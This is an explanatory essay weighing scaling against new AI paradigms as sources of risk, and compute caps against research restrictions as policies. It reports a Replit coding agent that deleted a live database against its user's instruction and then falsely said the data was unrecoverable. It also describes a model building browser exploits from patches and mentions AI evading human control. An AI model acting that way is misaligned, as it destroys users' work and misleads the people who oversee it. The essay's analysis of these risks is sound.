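# Does AI risk come from scaling existing models or from new architectures, and should research or computing power be restricted?

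## What are the two views, and what would each have us restrict?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved because developers use more computing power and because researchers find better ways to use it. Some people who worry that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm expect the danger to come from larger versions of today's systems, which would give governments a reason to limit computing power. Others expect it to come from a kind of system that nobody has invented yet, which would give governments a reason to limit research.

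### How developers make a large language model

The systems in dispute are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each is a neural network, made up of many simple processing units arranged in layers, with connections of varying strength between them. The numbers that set these strengths are the model's parameters. Training adjusts the parameters repeatedly so that the model makes fewer mistakes. A network's architecture is its design, meaning what parts it has and how they connect. Most leading models use the transformer, an architecture that dates from 2017. Its central mechanism, attention, identifies which parts of a text matter most to the word being processed.

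The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into stages. Developers first gather a very large amount of text and other data, then filter it and remove duplicates. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has absorbed a lot of information but is not yet a useful assistant. Post-training then combines further training on selected examples with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, has helped produce "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

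Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Few companies can make them, since developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of that money buys compute, the computing power used to train or run a system. Compute is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a basic arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, not the number per second.

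### Pretraining loss and the scaling law

Developers score a base model by its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The pretraining loss is the average over every token in the test text. A probability of 50% scores 0.69, 10% scores 2.30, and 100% scores 0, so lower is better. Some companies publish the same quantity as "log-perplexity". Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not cover reinforcement learning.

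Loss became important because it turned out to be predictable. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it falls along smooth curves as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the training compute. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

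L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/Nᵃ is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the loss added by limited training data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants and obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

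A companion rule puts the compute for a training run at about 6ND FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues explain the 6. Each parameter is used in two operations, one multiplication and one addition, for every token the model processes. Calculating how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, adding four more.

The language model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla with only 70 billion parameters but 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. They treat the two amounts of compute as equal. The loss formula gives roughly 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests, including by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad exam. Small differences in loss can therefore accompany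 noticeable differences in ability. Adding compute alone lowers the loss slowly. Doubling both Chinchilla's size and its data would quadruple its compute but lower the predicted loss only from 1.94 to about 1.89.

Researchers still use the formula and the 6ND rule, as in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026), but the constants hold only for one way of building and training a model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same formula to models that fill in a whole text over several passes instead of writing it token by token. The exponents were similar, but for a given amount of compute, the best model was smaller and trained on 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as the Chinchilla recipe prescribes.

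### Four sources of progress

Discussions of AI progress often fail to distinguish between more compute, new architectures, new training methods and better data. In the formula, more compute lets a developer raise N and D and move down an existing curve, while each of the other three produces a different curve.

The transformer was a clear case of a new architecture. It replaced the LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text strictly in order. Changing a transformer's shape has far less effect. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 and kept the number of parameters the same, the loss changed by only a few percent. A new architecture is not necessarily a new paradigm, meaning a way of building AI that differs in kind from today's language models. For example, a better replacement for the transformer might only make chatbots cheaper. A new paradigm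 might depend as much on a different training goal as on a different network.

New training methods can improve a model without changing its architecture. Chinchilla, for example, was a transformer like Gopher but had a better balance between size and data. Reasoning models are a more recent example. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of its models since 2022. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that this loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The post concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning.

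Better data comes from filtering, choosing the right mixture of texts, and having one model write training material for another. An essay in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

Analysts often express all gains from sources other than compute as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. The figure can depend on the scale at which they measure it. The sources of gains are hard to separate because developers change several things at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* says that heavier reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and more compute at the time of use all arrived within the same few months. *Interpreting a recent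 acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A curve of loss over time does not show how much of that change came from extra compute, and Raschka says he would like to see the same chart with training FLOP in place of dates.

Some gains come from outside the base model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list longer thinking when the model is used, tools and other software around the model, and access to restricted assets such as classified data. They report that a four-billion-parameter model performed on a par with larger reasoning models with one technique for adding compute at the time of use. A rule that counts only training compute would not account for this improvement.

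### The two views in brief

The scaling view holds that the essential discovery has already been made. On this view, a large enough network that learns to predict enough text acquires general abilities, and reinforcement learning turns them into skill at long and difficult tasks. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, says in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of the techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. If this view is right, more compute and ordinary refinements will make present systems dangerously capable, and it would be a mistake to wait for a new insight before acting.

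According to the new-paradigm view, today's models lack an ability that a truly dangerous system would need, and making them larger will not provide it. One candidate is learning from experience and retaining what was learned. Goemans and colleagues explain that today's models stay largely fixed after training because teaching a network new tasks tends to erode its skill at old ones. A researcher may one day find a method that provides the missing ability, and it might need much less compute than training does now. In that case, the necessary hardware is already widely owned, and the discovery could quickly lead to a dangerous system.

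Past progress does not show which view is right. Even if compute has driven most of the improvement so far, better methods could become the main source of progress if governments froze compute. Someone could also combine the two views, for instance by expecting scaled-up language models to become capable enough at research to invent the new paradigm themselves.

### What "drives risk" can mean

People who say that scaling or new ideas "drive" the risk may mean any of four things. Often they mean that one or the other will lead to dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help make biological weapons or to escape human control. Whether they are right depends on what existing methods can do with more compute, and on how likely researchers are to find a better method first.

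Others focus on how much warning each path would give. A training run that needs a giant data centre is hard to hide, and developers can use scaling laws to forecast its loss, though not what the model will be able to do. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's loss curve. A new paradigm would have no established curve. It might arrive as a sudden jump, or it might equally begin with weak prototypes and take years to mature, as neural networks did.

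Better methods also affect who could build a dangerous system. GovAI's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* argues that they lower the investment needed for a given capability, so more actors can reach it, but that those who spend most on compute still reach each new capability first. That argument assumes that everyone gets the same improvements. A group that kept a powerful method to itself could overtake richer rivals.

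The fourth meaning is the difficulty of making the resulting system safe. Developers have years of experience with language models, and reasoning models write out steps that people can read, though those steps don't always reflect how the model reached its answer. An unfamiliar architecture could make that experience useless. It could also be easier to understand than a transformer, but nobody can check until it exists.

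The four can vary independently. Scaling might be the more likely path to dangerous capability but also give more warning and leave fewer companies to watch. Someone who believed all of that could still worry more about a new paradigm.

### Compute caps and research restrictions

A compute cap is an upper limit, set by law or agreement, on the FLOP used in a training run. The compute thresholds discussed in LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* trigger duties such as testing but do not forbid the run. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, gives the main reasons why compute appeals to regulators: few actors can afford the largest data centres, the size of a run gives a rough idea of a model's capabilities before it exists, and chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. He worries that these advantages depend on dangerous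 models continuing to need a lot of compute. A cap on training also leaves researchers free to improve their methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, raise this problem about a limit on loss, but it also applies to a compute cap. Companies would accumulate better methods that they may not yet use, and this overhang, or unused potential, could leak to others or allow a rapid jump once the limit ends. They still favour a limit because the benefit of the extra time may outweigh the harm from the later jump.

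A research restriction is a ban, a licence or a secrecy rule on developing or publishing certain AI methods. Unlike a compute cap, it could in principle stop a method that needs little hardware. Larsen and colleagues would add a limit on progress in pretraining algorithms to the limit on loss, so that companies do not build up a stock of unused methods. But ideas are easy to share, regulators would have to describe a dangerous method before anyone has found it, and the same mathematics often has harmless uses. Kembery also cites the concern that excessive regulation could concentrate power in a few actors. A research restriction can also create its own overhang, because chips would keep accumulating while the methods stood still, and anyone who broke the rule could then use those chips.

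The scaling view fits naturally with compute caps and the new-paradigm view with research restrictions, though either view can support either restriction. Someone who believes in scaling may want to restrict research because better methods make any fixed cap weaker each year. A compute cap may also appeal to someone who expects a new paradigm, since inventing that paradigm could take a great many experiments, which also use compute.

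## Why do many researchers think scaling current systems is enough to be dangerous?

Many researchers hold this view because a model's loss falls predictably as its training compute grows, and lower loss has repeatedly brought new abilities. Investors also keep paying for more compute. These researchers argue that if some of the abilities still to come are dangerous, developers will reach them without inventing a new kind of AI.

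The link between compute and loss is the best-supported part of this argument. It is much less certain which abilities will follow from lower loss, or whether there will be enough money, electricity and chips for compute to keep growing.

### Where the idea came from

The case for scaling is older than ChatGPT. In his March 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that over seventy years of AI research, programs built on researchers' own understanding of a problem kept losing to simpler methods that used more computing power. Chess programs full of human strategy lost to massive search, and in speech recognition, statistical methods overtook hand-written knowledge about words and sounds. Sutton was writing about search and learning in general, and he has since said that he doubts language models are the right application of the lesson.

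Ten months after Sutton's essay, Kaplan and colleagues measured how language models' loss falls as training compute grows. They found that when neither model size nor data limits training, loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the training compute. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, whatever the starting point. Some of their trends held across a more than ten-million-fold range.

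In May 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in the paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, but it solved nearly all two-digit addition and subtraction problems. A version with 13 billion parameters solved only about half of them.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen offered an explanation the same month in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. A model learning to predict text gets better at common letters and words first, then at grammar and style. Most of its remaining mistakes are on words that depend on meaning, such as the result of a sum or the name of the character who did something three pages earlier. Training can reduce the model's prediction error further only by making it better at these. Gwern concluded that a simple architecture that works at any size will develop increasingly sophisticated behaviour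 as it grows, if its training data are varied enough.

Chinchilla's loss was only about 0.25 above that of a perfect predictor, according to the 2022 formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. If Gwern is right, much of what people would call intelligence lies in that small gap. Hoffmann and colleagues also advised increasing data in step with model size, which made the supply of text a possible limit.

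### From lower loss to new abilities

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But overall strength is easier to forecast than any particular ability. Someone who had tested only the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 would have had little reason to expect the full model to add numbers almost perfectly.

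Part of the difficulty in predicting what larger models will be able to do comes from how researchers mark tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on multiple-choice exams. For each question, they calculated how closely models' scores correlated with training compute. On one set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. When they compared the correct answer only with the other listed choices, that share fell to 40%, and it was lower still when they marked answers as simply right or wrong.

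A model's mark on a question also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 4%, but also raises the probability of one wrong answer from 1% to 5%. Its loss on the question improves, but its mark goes from right to wrong because the wrong answer is now more likely than the correct one.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more success by leaving loss out and predicting scores directly from compute. Across 130 experiments they found that the formula

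−log Q = A/Cᵃ

fits well. Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for lucky guesses, C is the training compute, and A and a are constants that differ from one benchmark (a standard test for AI models) to the next. The researchers fitted the constants on runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and then predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. Over twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by about two percentage points on average.

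This helps forecasting, but only over a short range. At the recent pace of frontier training, a factor of 6.7 is little more than a year's growth. Krajewski and colleagues also left out scores less than five points above guessing because they were too noisy. Their method therefore can't forecast abilities that smaller models don't yet show at all, and these might include dangerous ones.

Sceptics can argue that we can't know a lower loss will bring dangerous abilities if we can't predict which abilities it will bring. Researchers who think scaling is enough to be dangerous reply that models have kept gaining new abilities for years, and that developers who can't say what the next model will do should not assume it will be safe.

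### The "wall" of 2024 and 2025

In late 2024, many people in the industry began to say that pretraining had reached its limits. That December, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a large AI conference that pretraining in its current form would end because there is only one internet to take text from.

Two models seemed to confirm this in early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 had the largest known pretraining runs, but neither seemed much better than models trained with far less compute, as Redwood Research noted in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025). According to the essay, developers may have run short of good text, or more text of the same quality may have stopped helping much. OpenAI had also probably not applied reinforcement learning very effectively to GPT-4.5, whose size made this inconvenient, and Grok 3 appeared to be smaller than the best size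 for its compute.

Meanwhile, companies had found a better use for their chips in reinforcement learning. OpenAI reported using ten times as much compute on it for its reasoning model o3 as for the earlier o1. Progress sped up while pretraining seemed stuck. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

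OpenAI's loss figures, published in November 2026, make it easier to judge whether pretraining hit a wall. Loss was nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4.5 was larger than its neighbours and had a clearly lower loss, about the same as that of the much later GPT-5.5. Raschka concludes that pretraining never plateaued and had merely become boring. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's chart comes from how the company measured loss. The blog doubts this but grants that it is possible, since OpenAI says its test data are limited.

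If the chart is roughly right, the scaling law still held in 2025. Larger training runs still lowered the loss, but companies gained more by spending the same money on reinforcement learning. A limit of this kind can disappear when costs or methods change, and Cotra and Denain calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026.

If reinforcement learning on reasoning counts as a new paradigm, the progress of 2025 is evidence against the scaling view. Most believers in scaling see it as a refinement, because it starts from the same pretrained networks and also improves with more compute.

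### What language models can do in 2026

Mathematics is one of the clearest tests. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal in a contest for school students. By November 2026, the test had become research mathematics. Pachocki wrote that month that a model with a loss of about 0.76 on OpenAI's test data had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). He expects further "transformative capabilities" once the loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70.

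Broader measures have risen too. Epoch AI's figures for the Epoch Capabilities Index put GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro at about 159 in March 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

Their newsletter also describes a more worrying result from a long software task. In a controlled test, the model GLM 5.3 hacked six versions of Firefox, a web browser with more than 200 million users, without human help and for about $1,000 each. It built working attacks from patches that had not yet reached users. A patch is a change to a program's code that repairs a flaw, and anyone who studies it can work out what the flaw was and attack people who have not yet received the repair.

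Working from a patch is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the patch is a large hint. But criminals can use the same hint, and GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters and run it, and its developer cannot recall the copies.

Language models can also cause harm that nobody intends. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit, and he had told it to make no more changes without his permission. The agent deleted the app's live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. Lemkin described the episode in public posts, and Replit's chief executive apologised. Lemkin recovered the data, so the harm was small. But the agent was just an ordinary language model with permission to run commands, and companies now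 give such agents far more to do.

These cases support the claim that some serious risks can arise without a new paradigm. They are weaker evidence that more compute alone creates those risks, because developers also improved their data and training methods over the same years.

### How long can compute keep growing?

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026. That is almost 1,900 times the compute used to train Gopher, which DeepMind announced in December 2021, or growth of just under fivefold a year.

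Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Epoch AI finds that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance each year. Multiplying the two gives roughly the fivefold annual growth.

The largest run is not typical of all leading models, though. About half of the notable models in the database behind the GPT-6 Astra estimate, including many of the newest, have no compute figure. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, though a reply to the post points out that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more. Even so, some models near the frontier apparently needed only about a ninth of GPT-6 Astra's compute. This fits the fear that today's methods are enough to be dangerous, but it suggests that the size of a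 run matters less.

Epoch AI expects the main trends to continue through 2030. Several limits could slow them before then:

- **Time.** Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier models to reach that length around 2027. If everything else kept its pace, the fivefold growth would then drop to about 3.6-fold.
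- **Chips and money.** The computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter grows only about 2.5 times a year. Leading companies have outpaced this by taking a larger share of the total. Once they hold most of it, their growth will depend on overall chip production, and speeding that up would take dramatic economic changes, as Epoch AI notes, because capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year.
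- **Power.** The largest data centres are approaching one gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and a centre of that size takes about two years to build. The largest known site has the capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Meta expects to have 3.7 million at one site by January 2028. That is about 2.5 times as much in a little over a year, so a fivefold trend would require companies to link several sites or train for longer.
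- **Data.** Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, all of it would suffice for a run of about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which the fivefold trend would reach about two years after GPT-6 Astra. Developers can stretch the supply by repeating text and by having models write more.

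Redwood Research expected growth of about 3.5-fold a year and a further slowdown around 2029. In May 2025, it estimated that AI chips already used about 15% of chip factories' capacity, so that share can double fewer than three times before the industry must build more factories. Redwood's growth forecast is more cautious than Epoch AI's and looks reasonable given the limits above.

Slower growth in compute would only partly weaken the scaling argument. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, it would still increase almost 16-fold in three years, compared with 125-fold. Redwood Research expects AI progress not to slow until two or three years after compute growth does.

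### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Much of this evidence comes from tasks whose results can be checked, such as writing a proof or attacking a browser. Reinforcement learning also works most easily on these tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones, where success is hard to define. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

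Their objection matters because the most extreme scenarios involve open-ended work. An AI that took over AI research would have to choose good questions and notice when a project wasn't making progress. If scaling improves performance only on tasks a computer can grade, scores could keep rising without AI becoming able to do that kind of research. Kapoor and colleagues still expect abilities to keep improving quickly, and they call their results initial and plan to repeat the work with better models.

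Believers in scaling can reasonably reply that pretraining does not depend on checkable tasks, since it covers every kind of text, and that a model may be able to speed up research without doing it alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Globaia's summary of the assessment. METR guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the speed-up. AI mostly did this by helping human researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions of its own to the most important parts of training.

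That estimate is not conclusive, because METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, so scaling did not directly cause it.

The gap between the two kinds of task may therefore be real and lasting, but it offers little protection against dangerous tasks whose results can be checked, such as breaking into computers, where the scaling view already has strong evidence. The case is much less certain for dangers that depend on months of independent judgment, such as an AI running its own research programme or evading human control for a long time.

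## Why do others expect the danger to come from a new kind of AI?

Some researchers think language models will stay weak at open-ended work no matter how large they get. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and do almost any intellectual task as well as a person, to come from a different kind of system.

Someone can hold that belief without expecting danger. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and perhaps the best-known critic of language models, has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). The worry comes from a separate claim that a small group might find a method that needs little hardware and take it from unimpressive to superhuman before the rest of the world notices. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, makes the fullest case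 for this claim.

The claim that language models will stall is separate from the claim that a new kind of AI will emerge suddenly, though people often treat them as one. Language models could stall and a replacement could develop slowly, or they could keep improving for years until a sudden discovery overtakes them.

### Why language models might stall

LeCun began leading AI research at Facebook (now Meta) in 2013 and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which builds world models. These programs predict how a physical situation will develop and how each possible action would change it. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports on a July 2026 talk in which LeCun explained why he considers language models a dead end.

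He gave his reasons again in Seoul that October, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He argued that language is unusually easy to predict, while most events in the physical world are not. Predicting the next word therefore works well for programming and mathematics but leaves a model with a poor grasp of reality. A teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, but no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

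LeCun's older argument that language models become unreliable over long answers rests on the false assumption that a model can never recover from a mistake. Under that assumption, a model with a probability e of going wrong at each token gets an answer of n tokens right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and an answer of 500 tokens, that is about 0.7%. But reasoning models often detect a mistake and go back, and they now reach correct answers after many thousands of tokens.

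In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton objected that language models learn what a person would say, but have no goal in the world and no way to find out whether their words had a good result. Animals learn all their lives from the consequences of their actions. Sutton also applies the argument of his essay *The Bitter Lesson* to language models. Human text is a finite store of human knowledge, so a system built on it may eventually lose to one that produces its own data by acting. Reinforcement learning on mathematics partly answers his objection, since it gives a model a goal and checks its answers. But a model's parameters usually stop changing once its developer releases it.

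Ilya Sutskever takes a milder view. In November 2025 he told Patel that the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research. He compared today's models to a student who practises for 10,000 hours to win programming contests. He said a classmate who did nearly as well after only 100 hours would probably have the better career, because that talent is more general. He later added that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

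Byrnes has a more technical reason to expect a ceiling. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, Byrnes (2026) argues that language models owe far more of their ability to imitating human text than to reinforcement learning. In his made-up example, an untrained network would solve a problem with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, imitation raises this to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. If each doubling counts as one bit, imitation contributed about 322 bits and reinforcement learning about 10. Byrnes acknowledges that those last ten bits make the difference between a useless model and a useful one. But if he is right about the proportions, language models should do best where people have left plenty of concepts and examples to copy.

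Byrnes cites experiments in which models trained without reinforcement learning could usually solve the same problems as models trained with it, if given up to about a thousand attempts. He also warns that the experiments used older open models, and that another team reported problems the base model never solved. One reader asked why companies spend a fifth or more of their training compute on reinforcement learning if it adds so little information. Byrnes replied that the small change it makes is the one companies care about, and that they know no cheaper way to get it.

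### What the AAAI survey measured

Many researchers doubt that scaling will be enough. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey alongside a panel report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025). Of the respondents, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI.

Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented this as a verdict on large language models, but the question was about scaling up all current approaches, which leaves room for new ideas. Someone who expects AGI from a transformer with a better memory could answer "very unlikely" and still disagree with LeCun on most points. The survey therefore shows that most respondents expected AGI to require more than scaling, but not that they expected a new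 paradigm.

*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 67% of the 475 respondents worked in universities and 19% in companies. The Decoder adds that 53% were from North America. Academics may be more independent of the industry's hopes, but few of them can see the unreleased models that companies base their forecasts on. The date also matters, because everyone answered before AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and reasoning models had been on sale for only about six months when the report came out.

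The report's 24 panel members said AI systems had trouble with long-term planning, could not keep learning after training, and lacked the kind of memory people use to recall particular events. The panel also found gaps in the systems' understanding of cause and effect and of the physical world. These specific weaknesses are more useful than the 76% figure because researchers can check whether each one persists.

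### Byrnes's argument for a sudden arrival

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, bases his argument on the human brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The algorithm can't be very complicated, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome. Yet people used the same brain that evolved on the African savannah to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which nobody has discovered yet.

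He thinks language models lack this core, and that enormous amounts of compute and engineering make up for it. For example, he says they can't plan a company, found it and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human help. People can do this, so some algorithm must be able to.

Byrnes expects the missing algorithm to need very little hardware. He guesses that a single gaming graphics chip could train a human-level AI from scratch and run it at human speed. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new system would need about 2 × 10²². That is a twenty-fifth of what Gopher used and about 1/47,000 of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips running at full speed would finish the training in a little over three weeks.

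The system would not need a large amount of human text either. Byrnes points to deaf children in Nicaragua who had never encountered a grammatical language and created a new sign language with its own grammar. A language model trained on text without grammar would never do that. He compares his imagined system to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go only by playing against itself. AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to go far beyond it.

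The most important step in the argument is that little work would remain once the new approach does something impressive. A language model picks up useful skills early by copying people. A system that has to work everything out for itself would look useless for a long time, because language models can already do a great deal. By the time it could do valuable work that they can't, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. Byrnes thinks it would then take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, puts the same step at millions of person-years.

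He also doesn't see what would keep the system at a human level. Developers could add more artificial neurons, run them faster, or merge what many copies had learned. If they got stuck on a detail, they could look for the brain's solution in some 100,000 neuroscience papers. He expects the whole step to take two years at most, and possibly to happen within a single training run. AI would not need to improve itself for this to happen, though self-improvement could shorten the time further.

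Byrnes thinks a new kind of AI would arrive with very little warning, because superintelligence may emerge while its developers are still testing, before they have sold or even used an earlier version. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, so watching the giant data centres would help only slightly. He also expects the new kind of AI to be much harder to align with human wishes than a language model. He thinks it will "probably" arrive in 5 to 25 years.

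One objection is that companies have spent billions of dollars on AI and would have found such an algorithm if it existed. Byrnes answers that simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, sometimes come surprisingly late. He also gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize.

### Language-model history and Greenblatt's reply

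If a new method normally needs thousands of small improvements before it works well, then 30 person-years is far too few. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that language models did not need that many. He estimates that, apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have reduced training compute by less than a factor of ten since 2018. If he is right, researchers came close to the transformer's limits soon after they had it, and much of the later progress came from more compute and better data. A brain-like system would need little of either, so its developers could skip the years spent adding them and run many more experiments. Byrnes doesn't consider the comparison strong evidence, and other estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher than his.

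Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, replied in the comments on Byrnes's 2025 essay that he expects people to build a worse version of any new paradigm first. That version might need a thousand times as much compute as the brain for the same result, so it would first succeed on a very large cluster of chips. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone would use such a cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Governments would then be able to see the progress, and the companies with the most hardware would probably build such a system first.

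Greenblatt adds that a simple core does not guarantee fast development. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet those models took many years to develop.

Greenblatt also reads the history of Go differently. For a version of AlphaZero, each tenfold increase in compute added perhaps 2 to 4 standard deviations of skill, measured among human players. Going from skilled amateur to far above the world champion is a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations, so it would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top human experts. At that rate, the same gain would take almost 40,000 times as much compute. Whether the jump takes weeks or years therefore depends heavily on how much skill each tenfold increase adds, which nobody can measure for a system that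 doesn't exist.

Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about combining the new approach with the old. Greenblatt expects developers to add imitation of human data to an early brain-like system, making it useful sooner and its improvement more gradual. Byrnes replies that imitation would hinder the kind of learning he has in mind. He compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt responds that such a future would differ from the one Byrnes describes, because language models would already have automated much human work and the system that overtook them would use vast computing resources.

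Another commenter questioned using the brain as evidence. Evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm may combine about twenty separate innovations. Researchers might find a few of them, build a mediocre AGI, and then need years to find the rest. A possible answer is that engineers who copy a finished machine piece by piece may see nothing work until they add the last part.

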